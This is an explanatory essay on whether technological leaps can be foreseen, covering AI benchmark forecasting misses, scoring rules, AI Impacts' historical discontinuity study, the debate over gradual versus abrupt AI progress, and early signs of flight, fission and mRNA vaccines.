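# Sudden technological leaps and missed forecasts: whether leaps can be foreseen and how to revise timelines afterwards

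## What a technological leap and a missed forecast are

Technological forecasting means estimating what a technology will be able to do by a given date, or when it will reach a given milestone. A technological leap is an improvement in what a technology can do that looks large and fast to observers. Determining whether the improvement also broke with the earlier trend requires measurement. Forecasts fail most visibly when leaps occur, and after each failure forecasters must decide how much to revise their forecasts for dates still to come.

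In August 2021 a machine-learning research group opened a contest to predict, among other things, the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best score when the contest opened was 6.9%. According to *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the forecasters' central estimate was 12.7%, and the actual best score was 50.3%.

The COVID-19 vaccine also came sooner than many people expected. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and the US drug regulator, the FDA (2020), first authorised a vaccine for emergency use on 11 December. Early in the pandemic Anthony Fauci, a senior US government scientist, had given a timeline of 12 to 18 months. The vaccine arrived sooner than that, though POZ's *FDA Authorizes First US COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) still called the timeline optimistic.

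The MATH score came from a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such a model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text before it. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives higher probability to the words that actually follow. The finished model writes by picking a likely continuation, adding it to the text and repeating the process. It can produce an essay, a computer program or the solution to a problem this way.

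MATH is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage right. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) describes MATH as asking for free-form answers, and MMLU, another benchmark that forecasters have often tried to predict, as a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. A score depends on both the model and how its developers ran it. Forecasters usually predict the best published score, which also depends on who tried and how hard. Equal gains in ability don't always raise the percentage by equal amounts. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, and that a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve about 11% of such problems. If its reliability at each step rises to 90%, it will solve about 35%. A modest gain in a basic skill can therefore look like a leap in the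 score.

### Three meanings of "out of nowhere"

People who say that a leap came out of nowhere may mean that it had no early signs. An early sign is a result, an investment or a trend, visible before the leap, that raised its probability. To support this claim, a historian would have to search the papers, patents, budgets and performance data from before the leap and find nothing that should have led a careful reader to consider it more likely. If the claim is true, the leap should also have surprised the people who made the breakthrough, so their grant applications and internal plans would show no expectation of it. The absence of early signs is hard to establish, and a single document from before the leap can disprove it.

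Others mean that signs existed but only insiders knew of them. Dated internal records would show this if nothing equivalent was public at the time. So would better forecasts by insiders than by equally skilled outsiders. The MATH result is a weak example. Its developers released the 50.3% score on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for, and must have known of it somewhat earlier. But private knowledge can explain an outsider's error only if insiders had it before the outsider made the forecast, and the contest had stopped taking entries at the end of September 2021.

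The remaining possibility is that the signs were public and forecasters discounted them. Evidence for this would be a public source older than the forecast, along with some record of how forecasters treated it, such as a written rationale that mentions the sign but gives it little weight, or a rival forecast that used the sign and did better. A reader's comment on *AI forecasting one year in* gives a possible example. Scores on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% in the paper that introduced it to 49% within a year, and these figures were publicly available in 2021. But one example picked out after the event is weak evidence, and the commenter admitted to reasoning in hindsight. A sign is informative only if it appears more often before leaps than before projects that came to nothing, so the comparison must include failed projects too.

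In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere suspects that AI is a field in which often nobody has considered the correct hypothesis. The essay's example is the rise of large language models, which observers in general failed to predict, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that had spent years studying the dangers of advanced AI. If Sempere is right, some public signs went unused because nobody had thought of the hypothesis they supported. This failure is different from considering a sign and judging it to be weak evidence, and it probably calls for a different remedy.

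### Probabilistic forecasts and how questions resolve

Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what forecasters believed at the time. Fauci's estimate of 12 to 18 months reveals little, because it doesn't show how likely he thought 11 months was. A probabilistic forecast would show this, because it spreads a total probability of 100% over all the possible outcomes. Percentiles summarise that spread. For example, a hypothetical forecast of a benchmark score might have its 5th percentile at 8%, its median at 13% and its 95th percentile at 25%. The forecaster thinks the score is as likely to be below 13% as above it, and sees a 5% chance of a score above 25%. The regions beyond the outer percentiles are called the tails.

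A miss is an outcome that the forecast gave a low probability, such as one beyond the 95th percentile. On the invented forecast, a score of 18% would differ from the median without being a miss, while a score of 50% would be a bad miss. The real MATH result was a miss because it lay in the far tail of the contest's distribution. When the uncertain quantity is a date, such as the year a machine first does a specified task, forecasters call the distribution a timeline.

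People can judge a forecast only if they agree on what happened. A forecasting question resolves when somebody settles it by a rule fixed in advance. The forecasting platform Metaculus tries to specify each question so that people understand, before and afterwards, which outcomes count. Small details can matter a great deal. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the 50.3% score on MATH would not have counted, and the forecasters would have looked much better. Vague concepts cause more trouble than deadlines. Misha Yagudin, a forecaster who gave early input to Sempere's essay, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level" artificial general intelligence precise enough to forecast. Two people with identical expectations could give dates years apart because they used different definitions.

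### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) argue that forecasts should also be sharp, meaning concentrated on a narrow range of outcomes. They simulated 10,000 rounds in which a computer drew a number from a bell curve whose centre moved from round to round. One imaginary forecaster knew the centre every time, while another knew only the long-run pattern. Both were calibrated, and their 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% and 90.7% of rounds respectively. But the informed forecaster's intervals were much more useful because they were only 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the other's.

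Scoring rules combine the two virtues in one number. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed a score designed to give weather forecasters no reason to state anything but what they believed. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is now usually the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures, so the worst possible score is 2. On that scale, ten actual rain forecasts averaged 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

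The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With 70% on an event that happens, the score is ln 0.7, or −0.36; if the event fails to happen, it is ln 0.3, or −1.20. Scores closer to zero are better. As Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, point out, the logarithmic rule is the more sensitive of the two at small probabilities, and a few values make the difference plain:

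| Probability given to what happened | Brier score (0 is best) | Logarithmic score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 |
| 1% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | −6.91 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who gave a leap one chance in a hundred from one who gave it one in a thousand. The logarithmic score does distinguish them, but it also lets a single very bad forecast dominate a long record. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the logarithmic score uses the height of the forecast's probability curve at the actual outcome. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the platform adds a thin uniform layer to every such curve so that a completely unexpected outcome doesn't produce an extreme score.

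Both rules are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best average score by reporting what they believe. Some simple rules lack this property. Suppose the score were just the probability given to the right answer, and the question were whether a fair die will show a six. A forecaster who honestly answered 17% would average 0.72, and one who lowered the answer to 5% would average 0.80. Under the logarithmic score, the honest forecaster does better, averaging −0.45 against −0.54.

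### Where the forecasts come from

Expert surveys question people who work in a field. Most question them only once, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel survey that follows AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years.

Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy, mostly on short-range questions. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which was one of six teams in a tournament on forecasting geopolitical events between a few months and a year ahead. The project recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most successful 2% superforecasters, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that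 they stayed accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, which is harder to attribute to luck than one good year. Whether they are as accurate on long-range questions is still unknown. Sempere warns that assuming "things will change more slowly than you think" may be a good habit for questions about next year and a bad one for questions about the next few decades.

Crowd platforms collect forecasts from many people and combine them. Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Hypermind, which hosted the MATH contest, recruits forecasters and pays them according to a proper scoring rule. The contest offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. On some questions, Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so a recorded forecast may look more confident than the forecaster was. In prediction markets,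 traders buy and sell shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast probability.

Simple extrapolation assumes, without any judgement about the particular case, that either nothing will change or the recent trend will continue. It is harder to beat than it sounds. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts. When the organisers reviewed the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Individual forecasters did no better than either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual but still did not beat the trend line. The institute attributes this to the fact that many of the questions concerned rare events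 that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Extrapolation works well for such questions but fails when a technology leaps.

AI systems have recently started forecasting too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI forecasters in the summer of 2026, but by a margin that chance could easily explain. It is much less clear how AI systems handle long-range or very unusual events, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* acknowledges.

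### One surprise and a run of surprises

Even a perfect forecaster sometimes misses. One outcome in twenty should land above the forecaster's 95th percentile, so a person who makes a hundred unrelated forecasts should expect about five such surprises, and people will remember those five. Because each question yields only one outcome, it takes many questions to tell a forecaster who rightly said 70% from one who wrongly said 60%. Metaculus cautions that the score on a single question is not very informative.

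Rare events make forecasters harder to judge, because a long record of correctly predicting that nothing dramatic will happen is poor evidence of how well a forecaster understands leaps. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years to arrive on average, and until then whoever says "about 0%" has the better record. Suppose that one forecaster says 2% every year, another says 0.1%, and the catastrophe comes in year 50. After 49 years their logarithmic scores total −0.99 and −0.05, so the second forecaster is ahead despite giving the wrong probability. The fiftieth year adds −3.9 to the first total and −6.9 to the second, which puts the first forecaster ahead.

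Several outcomes in the same tail are stronger evidence of a flawed forecasting method than one. Gneiting and colleagues recommend recording the percentile at which each outcome fell in its forecast and plotting the results. For a good forecaster, the percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Crowding at both ends suggests that the distributions were too narrow, a hump in the middle that they were too wide, and a slope towards one end that they were biased. If the forecasts are sound and the questions unrelated, the outcomes of two forecasts will both exceed the 95th percentile once in 400 tries, and the outcomes of three will all exceed it once in 8,000.

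Real forecasting questions are seldom independent. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3% to the eventual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Progress was faster than they expected all four times, but only the Olympiad result was improbable enough to count as a miss at the one-in-twenty threshold. Multiplying the four figures gives odds of roughly 1 in 32,000, which would count heavily against the forecasts if the questions were independent. But the same kind of AI system produced all four results, and one unforeseen improvement could have raised every score. If the outcomes were completely dependent, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the individual figures. The right number lies somewhere between, and Gneiting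 and colleagues observe that such dependence often hinders formal tests. Even a probability of 2.3% is much stronger evidence against the forecasts than any one of the benchmark results alone.

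## Measuring whether progress jumped

A result can surprise forecasters and still lie on the old trend, if they misread the trend or never looked at it. To check whether progress jumped, one can extrapolate the earlier rate and compare the projection with what happened. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, did this for technologies ranging from pyramids to superconductors. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) calls an abrupt departure from the trend a discontinuity and measures its size in years. A 50-year discontinuity is an advance that came 50 years earlier than it would have at the old rate.

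Researchers at AI Impacts began with a suspected leap, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and chose a quantity that it should have improved, such as the weight of cotton one worker could gin in a day. They then collected dated records of the best performance. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they decided for each new record whether the earlier ones looked more like a straight line, which rises by the same amount every year, or an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage. They also decided when that trend had begun. They used the average rate between the trend's first and last records as the earlier rate of progress.

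The researchers divided the new advance by the earlier rate of progress to find how many years of progress it contained, then subtracted the years since the previous record. Without this subtraction, a field that made no progress for a century and then caught up with its trend would appear to have leapt a hundred years ahead.

AI Impacts ignored discontinuities of less than ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". It called a discontinuity "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier records formed a trend clear enough for the new one to fall plainly outside it. Columbus's second voyage, for example, was so much faster than his first that it gives a discontinuity of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. But he had reached America by accident the first time and now knew where he was going, and AI Impacts did not count the discontinuity as robust.

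### A worked example: the 1858 telegraph cable

Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America travelled by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the average speed at which a 140-character message could cross the ocean. The record rose from 10.98 knots in 1841 to 14.15 knots in 1856, a gain of 0.2113 knots a year.

The first telegraph cable opened in August 1858. Allowing for the time it took to transmit 140 characters, the message crossed at an effective 454.8 knots. On a straight-line trend the calculation is:

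(454.8 − 14.15) ÷ 0.2113 ≈ 2,085 years of progress

Two years had passed since the last ship record, so the discontinuity is about 2,083 years, although AI Impacts reports 2,085. Assuming an exponential trend instead gives a discontinuity of 203 years. The ships' speed had been growing by about 1.7% a year, and a 32-fold increase at that rate takes about 205 years, from which the same two years are subtracted.

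AI Impacts warns that it did not thoroughly vet the data, but in this case the main conclusion would hold even if the data were considerably wrong. If the cable had been half as fast, the discontinuity would still exceed a century on either trend.

### What the researchers found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, although AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, a 2020 summary by the project's lead author, Katja Grace, gives the number as 37 in one place and 38 in another. Sixty-three events produced a discontinuity of at least ten years. Ten of them were both large and robust:

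| Date | Event | Measure | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
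| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German artillery piece | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| 1945 | First nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
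| 1987 | YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Five more events caused robust discontinuities of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 jet, some pellets shot into space in 1957 and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper. The remaining 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, and often by more than a hundred, but the trend was too unclear for the departure to mean much.

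Several famous inventions are missing from the list. Penicillin produced no discontinuity of even ten years in American deaths from syphilis. Deaths fell fast around the time it was introduced, but the steepest fall came slightly before doctors could have been using it widely. An earlier drug also already worked, though it was much more unpleasant to take. Whitney's cotton gin was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the trend was too noisy to support a firm conclusion. The printing press sharply increased the number of books, but the data came at intervals of 50 or 100 years, and nearby centuries had seen jumps of similar size. Its effect on the pace of growth was clearer, as the doubling time for book production fell from 104 years to 43.

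The two AI trends were smooth by this standard. The best chess programs improved without a ten-year discontinuity between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an important image-recognition contest in 2012, did not produce one in the contest's error rate either, although only two earlier years of results were available for comparison.

Many of the large jumps came when a new kind of machine overtook an old one. The 1919 transatlantic flight is the best example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest ocean liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. But it could fly only a few hundred feet. Ships kept the Atlantic speed record for another 16 years while aeroplanes grew faster. When an aeroplane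 could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across, the record rose from 26 knots to 106.

Forecasters could have seen this coming by plotting the speed and range of aeroplanes, but not by plotting Atlantic crossings alone. Grace makes the same point about ballistic missiles. A missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The first one to cross was therefore bound to be much faster than any aeroplane, and forecasters could have used the progress of shorter-range rockets to estimate when that would happen.

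Not all the jumps fit this pattern. The *Great Eastern* was a steamship like others, but about five times as heavy as any before it. As far as Grace could tell, it existed because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. It ran at a loss for years, and apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest temperature of superconduction rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. This suggests that a forecaster who has just been surprised by a jump should expect faster progress to follow. Grace called it a quick observation that needed checking. When records are far apart, a change of pace that begins between two of them will look like a jump, so some of the discontinuities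 may simply be changes of pace.

### How much depends on the choices

The telegraph's 2,085-year jump applies only to short messages. The first cable, which failed after six weeks, took sixteen and a half hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria. At that rate, a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) reports no ten-year discontinuity between 1840 and 2015 in capacity multiplied by distance, another reasonable measure of communication. AI Impacts notes that the page contains uncorrected errors but thinks they are unlikely to affect the conclusion.

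Nuclear weapons also look less abrupt when measured by cost. They released thousands of times more energy per unit of weight than earlier explosives, but it is not clear that they made explosions any cheaper. A measure can be contrived to show a jump, so the researchers excluded measures too far from anyone's concerns to be informative, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. They did include narrow measures, but expected these to jump more often. For instance, measuring message speed only across the Atlantic leaves out semaphore towers, which had already sped up messages on land.

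The choice of trend can matter even more. *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (Grace, 2015) put the nuclear jump at about 6,000 years by counting doublings. Explosives had doubled in power less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once. The later estimate of 7,000 years also assumes exponential growth, and a straight line through the same data gives about 3.8 million years. For the *Great Eastern*, replacing the exponential curve with a hyperbola cuts the discontinuity from about 400 years to 11 or 13. The hyperbola fitted the growth of Royal Navy ships better, but it implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been much more than a decade ahead of it.

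The ten-year threshold can miss very large jumps in AI. In a comment on Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a reader imagined a secret American AI project that cost $1 trillion when the biggest known projects cost about $100 million. Computing power for the largest AI systems had been growing so fast that a ten-thousandfold jump would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts would not have counted it as a discontinuity, even though a forecaster predicting the next year's best system would have been badly wrong.

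Jumps are also harder to identify on a new benchmark, which has few earlier scores. AI Impacts did not look for a discontinuity at any point with fewer than two earlier records, because there was no trend to compare it with. MATH was only a few months old when the 2021 forecasting contest opened, so there was hardly any established trend for the score of 50.3% to break. MATH scores alone are therefore not enough to tell whether progress had jumped.

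### How often technologies jump

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. This is a poor estimate of how often technologies in general jump, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching for images of abrupt graphs, then favoured those that looked promising and had data. The group describes its results as a loose upper bound, though it examined some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps at other times.

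Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably hadn't chosen them for their discontinuities. The list included aviation, radar, candles, condoms and roller coasters. After reading a little about each technology, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies (24%) had a big discontinuity. If a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter tests, about four of the 50 (8%) would have a large and robust one.

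These are one person's quick judgements, and the assumed third is little more than a guess. A commenter from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found eight technologies on both. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly big discontinuities, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. Applying that proportion to all twelve would give about five technologies in 50 instead of four, though seven cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The commenter also pointed out that Sempere's categories differed greatly in breadth. Robotics contains many separate trends, any of which might jump, so a base rate for whole fields will overstate the chance that a particular trend within a field will jump.

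The chance of a large jump in any given year is much lower. AI Impacts found an average of about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years of each trend. Sempere reached a similar figure by multiplying a roughly 10% chance that a technology ever has such a jump by a 1% chance per year if it does. For AI, Sempere raised these to 30% and 2%, or 0.6% a year, but admitted having no principled basis for the adjustment.

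Jumps worth a century of progress are rare in any given year, but common enough over the life of a technology that forecasters can't rule them out. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes even ten-year jumps as seemingly rare on measures that people naturally care about. Grace concluded from the completed study that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common". Neither base rate covers smaller jumps, worth perhaps two or three years of progress, which are enough to ruin a forecast about next year.

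### The argument over gradual progress

Another commenter on Sempere's essay doubted that any of this was useful. The commenter argued that with enough archival digging and hindsight, almost anything can look continuous, including the Industrial Revolution, and that it would be better to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. Progress in shipbuilding may have been smooth for European shipbuilders, but it was abrupt for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that the essay had not explained jumps away like this. It counted radar as a big discontinuity, even though radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, because the whole process was so fast.

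Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long had much the same disagreement. (They also made different forecasts about AI at the mathematical olympiad.) Christiano expects AI to transform the world gradually, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains as the world economy doubling within four years before it ever doubles within one. It now doubles in about 25 years.

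Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is usually easier to make than the thing itself. If many people are trying to make it, and the worse version is almost as valuable, somebody will make the worse version first. This argument doesn't apply to an Atlantic telegraph, because a cable that stops 95% of the way across carries no messages.

The history of Atlantic travel gives the first requirement some support. From 1841 to 1909, passenger liners set the speed records, which improved in small steps as the liners' owners competed for an unofficial title, the Blue Riband. Aircraft later improved the record in bigger jumps, when people seem to have cared less about it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* treats this as weak evidence that progress is jumpier where it receives less attention. The evidence is weak because aeroplanes also differ from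 liners in many other ways.

In his September 2021 reply to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky accepted that one can nearly always find a precursor, but denied that it must have had a proportionate effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago, it was almost able to do so, but it was useless as a power source. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 aeroplane, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. A smooth accumulation of ideas and parts can therefore abruptly change what the finished machine does. Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. A commenter on Sempere's essay attributed that jump to a sudden increase in the resources spent on Go, which someone watching budgets might have anticipated.

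*Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* (Christiano, Ngo, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2021) includes a disagreement about the Wright brothers. Christiano granted that the Wrights knew something others did not, but argued that making an invention valuable usually takes a great deal of work, and that larger rewards attract more people to do it. A surprise like theirs should therefore be less likely in a big industry. Yudkowsky agreed about the work but rejected the conclusion, because he thought that core research often doesn't benefit from more than about 50 people and that there may be no earlier product that does much of the same job.

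Their disagreement about 1903 is fairly small. They differ mainly over whether creating human-level AI will resemble progress in a large, mature industry or the work of a few people who find something everyone else has overlooked. Base rates from bridges and ships can't settle this alone, and two other participants argued about how much weight to give base rates. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed starting from the historical frequency of jumps, say one technology in 20, and then adjusting for what is known about the case at hand. Learning that a new bomb relied on entirely new physics would justify a large adjustment, but Shah saw nothing comparable in AI.

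Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought the starting point would hardly matter once you knew what sort of technology was involved, just as a customer in a bookshop doesn't worry that most shops sell no books. Human intelligence had already transformed the world once, so he thought the relevant evidence about a machine with similar abilities would come from computer science and the study of the mind. Sempere noted that 5% was well below the 24% found in the Wikipedia sample. But, as another reader replied, the 24% covers a jump at any time in a technology's history, while the debate concerned a jump at one particular stage, which must be less likely.

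Shah's procedure seems better for a forecaster who lacks a well-tested theory of the technology, because it allows for Bensinger's kind of evidence when there is any. But the forecaster has to notice that evidence, and the history of flight and nuclear energy shows how hard that can be even for the people who know most.

### Flight and fission

There were signs for years that heavier-than-air flight was coming. In the 1890s Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides in Germany, and in 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unpiloted steam-powered model for more than half a mile. Yet one much-quoted verdict, attributed to the astronomer Simon Newcomb, was that such flight was "impractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible".

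Writers on forecasting like to quote Wilbur Wright as predicting in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, two years before he and his brother Orville did so. The quotation comes from a speech Wilbur gave to the Aéro-Club de France in Paris in November 1908, in which he recalled having said this to Orville. It is a self-deprecating story that a successful inventor told seven years later, and it gives no probability. It is still decent evidence that one of the best-informed people in the world was discouraged after a disappointing season of gliding. The brothers soon had reason to reconsider, because they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel in autumn 1901 and flew a glider they could control properly in 1902. Few outsiders knew enough about these results to revise their own expectations.

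Physicists had known since the early 1900s that radioactive atoms release far more energy than any chemical reaction. Ernest Rutherford helped to establish this, but on 11 September 1933 he told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". According to the next day's report in *The Times*, he was discussing the bombardment of atoms with particles, which he called a very poor and inefficient way to produce energy. He was right about the experiments of 1933, but popular retellings often turn his remark into a claim that nobody could ever release atomic energy.

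If he meant the remark as a forecast, his mistake was to assume that later methods would have the same limits. The year before, James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, which enters atomic nuclei easily. The physicist Leo Szilard read the report in *The Times* and, by his own later account, was annoyed enough to look for a way round the objection. He soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each split atom would release neutrons that split others, but he did not know which element would sustain one.

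In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann's experiments in Berlin showed that neutrons could split uranium. Within months physicists published evidence that the splitting released more neutrons. A careful reader in 1933 could have given atomic power a better chance than Rutherford did, but could not have said when it would come. By the summer of 1939 the same reader had strong public evidence that a chain reaction might be possible, six years before the atomic bomb produced the largest jump in explosive power on record.

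## Looking for early signs: mRNA vaccines before 2020

The researchers who developed mRNA vaccines published their work for thirty years, whereas physicists soon stopped publishing on fission because of the war. The mRNA papers, along with trial registers and funding announcements, show what a careful outsider could have known on 31 December 2019, the day health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases.

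### How an mRNA vaccine works

A vaccine introduces the immune system to some part of a virus, so that the body responds faster to the virus itself. Many older vaccines contain killed or weakened viruses, or proteins from them. Manufacturers need large cultures of living cells to produce these, which limits how fast they can respond to an outbreak, according to the Nobel Assembly (2023). The Assembly awarded that year's prize in medicine to Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman for their work on mRNA.

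An mRNA vaccine instead contains instructions for making a viral protein. Messenger RNA, or mRNA, is a working copy of a gene, a chain made from four kinds of chemical letters that cells read to build a protein. Cells take up the injected mRNA, make the protein for a while and then break the mRNA down. The immune system learns to recognise the protein. In the COVID-19 vaccines, this protein is the spike, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells.

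To make an mRNA vaccine against a new virus, a manufacturer changes the mRNA's sequence and keeps nearly everything else the same. In their 2018 review, *mRNA vaccines*, Pardi, Hogan and colleagues therefore thought the method especially suitable for responding to new diseases. But developers first had to make the mRNA, keep it from provoking the wrong immune response, get it into cells and give the resulting protein the right shape.

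During the 1980s biologists learned to make mRNA efficiently without living cells, using an enzyme that assembles RNA to match a DNA template. The molecule also needs a chemical cap at one end and a tail at the other, which make it more stable and help cells read it. In 1990 researchers reported that they had injected such mRNA into mice and detected the protein it coded for. By 2018 a litre of reaction mixture could yield more than two grams of mRNA. The first authorised COVID-19 vaccine contains 30 micrograms per dose (Pascolo, 2021, *Synthetic Messenger RNA-Based Vaccines*), so a litre could supply more than 60,000 doses before any losses.

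The immune response to synthetic mRNA was a harder problem. A vaccine should provoke a response to the viral protein, but cells also reacted to the mRNA itself as if it came from an invading microbe. They became inflamed and made less protein. Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues (2005), in *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors*, found a remedy. They exposed human dendritic cells, which alert the rest of the immune system, to RNA from several natural sources and measured how much of an inflammatory protein the cells released. Bacterial RNA provoked a strong response, but mammalian transfer RNA, many of whose letters carry small chemical modifications, provoked none.

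The team then made synthetic RNA with modified letters. Unmodified RNA activated TLR7 and TLR8, two receptors that cells use to detect microbes, but modified RNA did not. Modifying just three to six of a molecule's 1,571 letters detectably reduced the inflammatory response, and modifying 14 to 29 cut it by about half. In dendritic cells taken directly from blood, only changes to the letter U had this effect. Both mRNA vaccines authorised in 2020 replace every U with a modified version.

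The 2005 paper dealt mostly with how the immune system distinguishes microbial RNA from the body's own, so few people would have read it as news about vaccines. However, the researchers' institution, Penn Medicine (2005), announced that the researchers planned to study whether modified RNA could deliver therapeutic molecules to diseased cells. In 2008 and 2010, Karikó, Weissman and their co-workers published evidence that the modifications also made cells produce much more protein. In *Generating the optimal mRNA for therapy*, Karikó, Muramatsu and colleagues (2011) removed contaminants from the mRNA that still activated the immune system, which raised protein production in human dendritic cells by as much as a thousandfold.

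Delivery was difficult because enzymes outside cells quickly destroy bare mRNA, and the mRNA doesn't easily cross the cell's outer membrane. Developers solved both problems by enclosing it in lipid nanoparticles, fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide. One of the lipids becomes positively charged in acid. This charge helps the particle form around the negatively charged mRNA, and later helps the mRNA escape the acidic compartment that holds it after it enters the cell. Other ingredients stabilise the particle and keep it in circulation longer.

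mRNA researchers took this technology from a neighbouring field. Companies had spent more than a decade developing lipid particles for small interfering RNA, which switches genes off. Researchers published evidence that the particles could deliver self-amplifying mRNA, a longer type that copies itself inside the cell, in 2012, and ordinary mRNA in 2015. In 2018 American and European regulators approved Onpattro, a small interfering RNA drug in lipid nanoparticles. Anyone who doubted that regulators would accept such particles in people then had less reason to.

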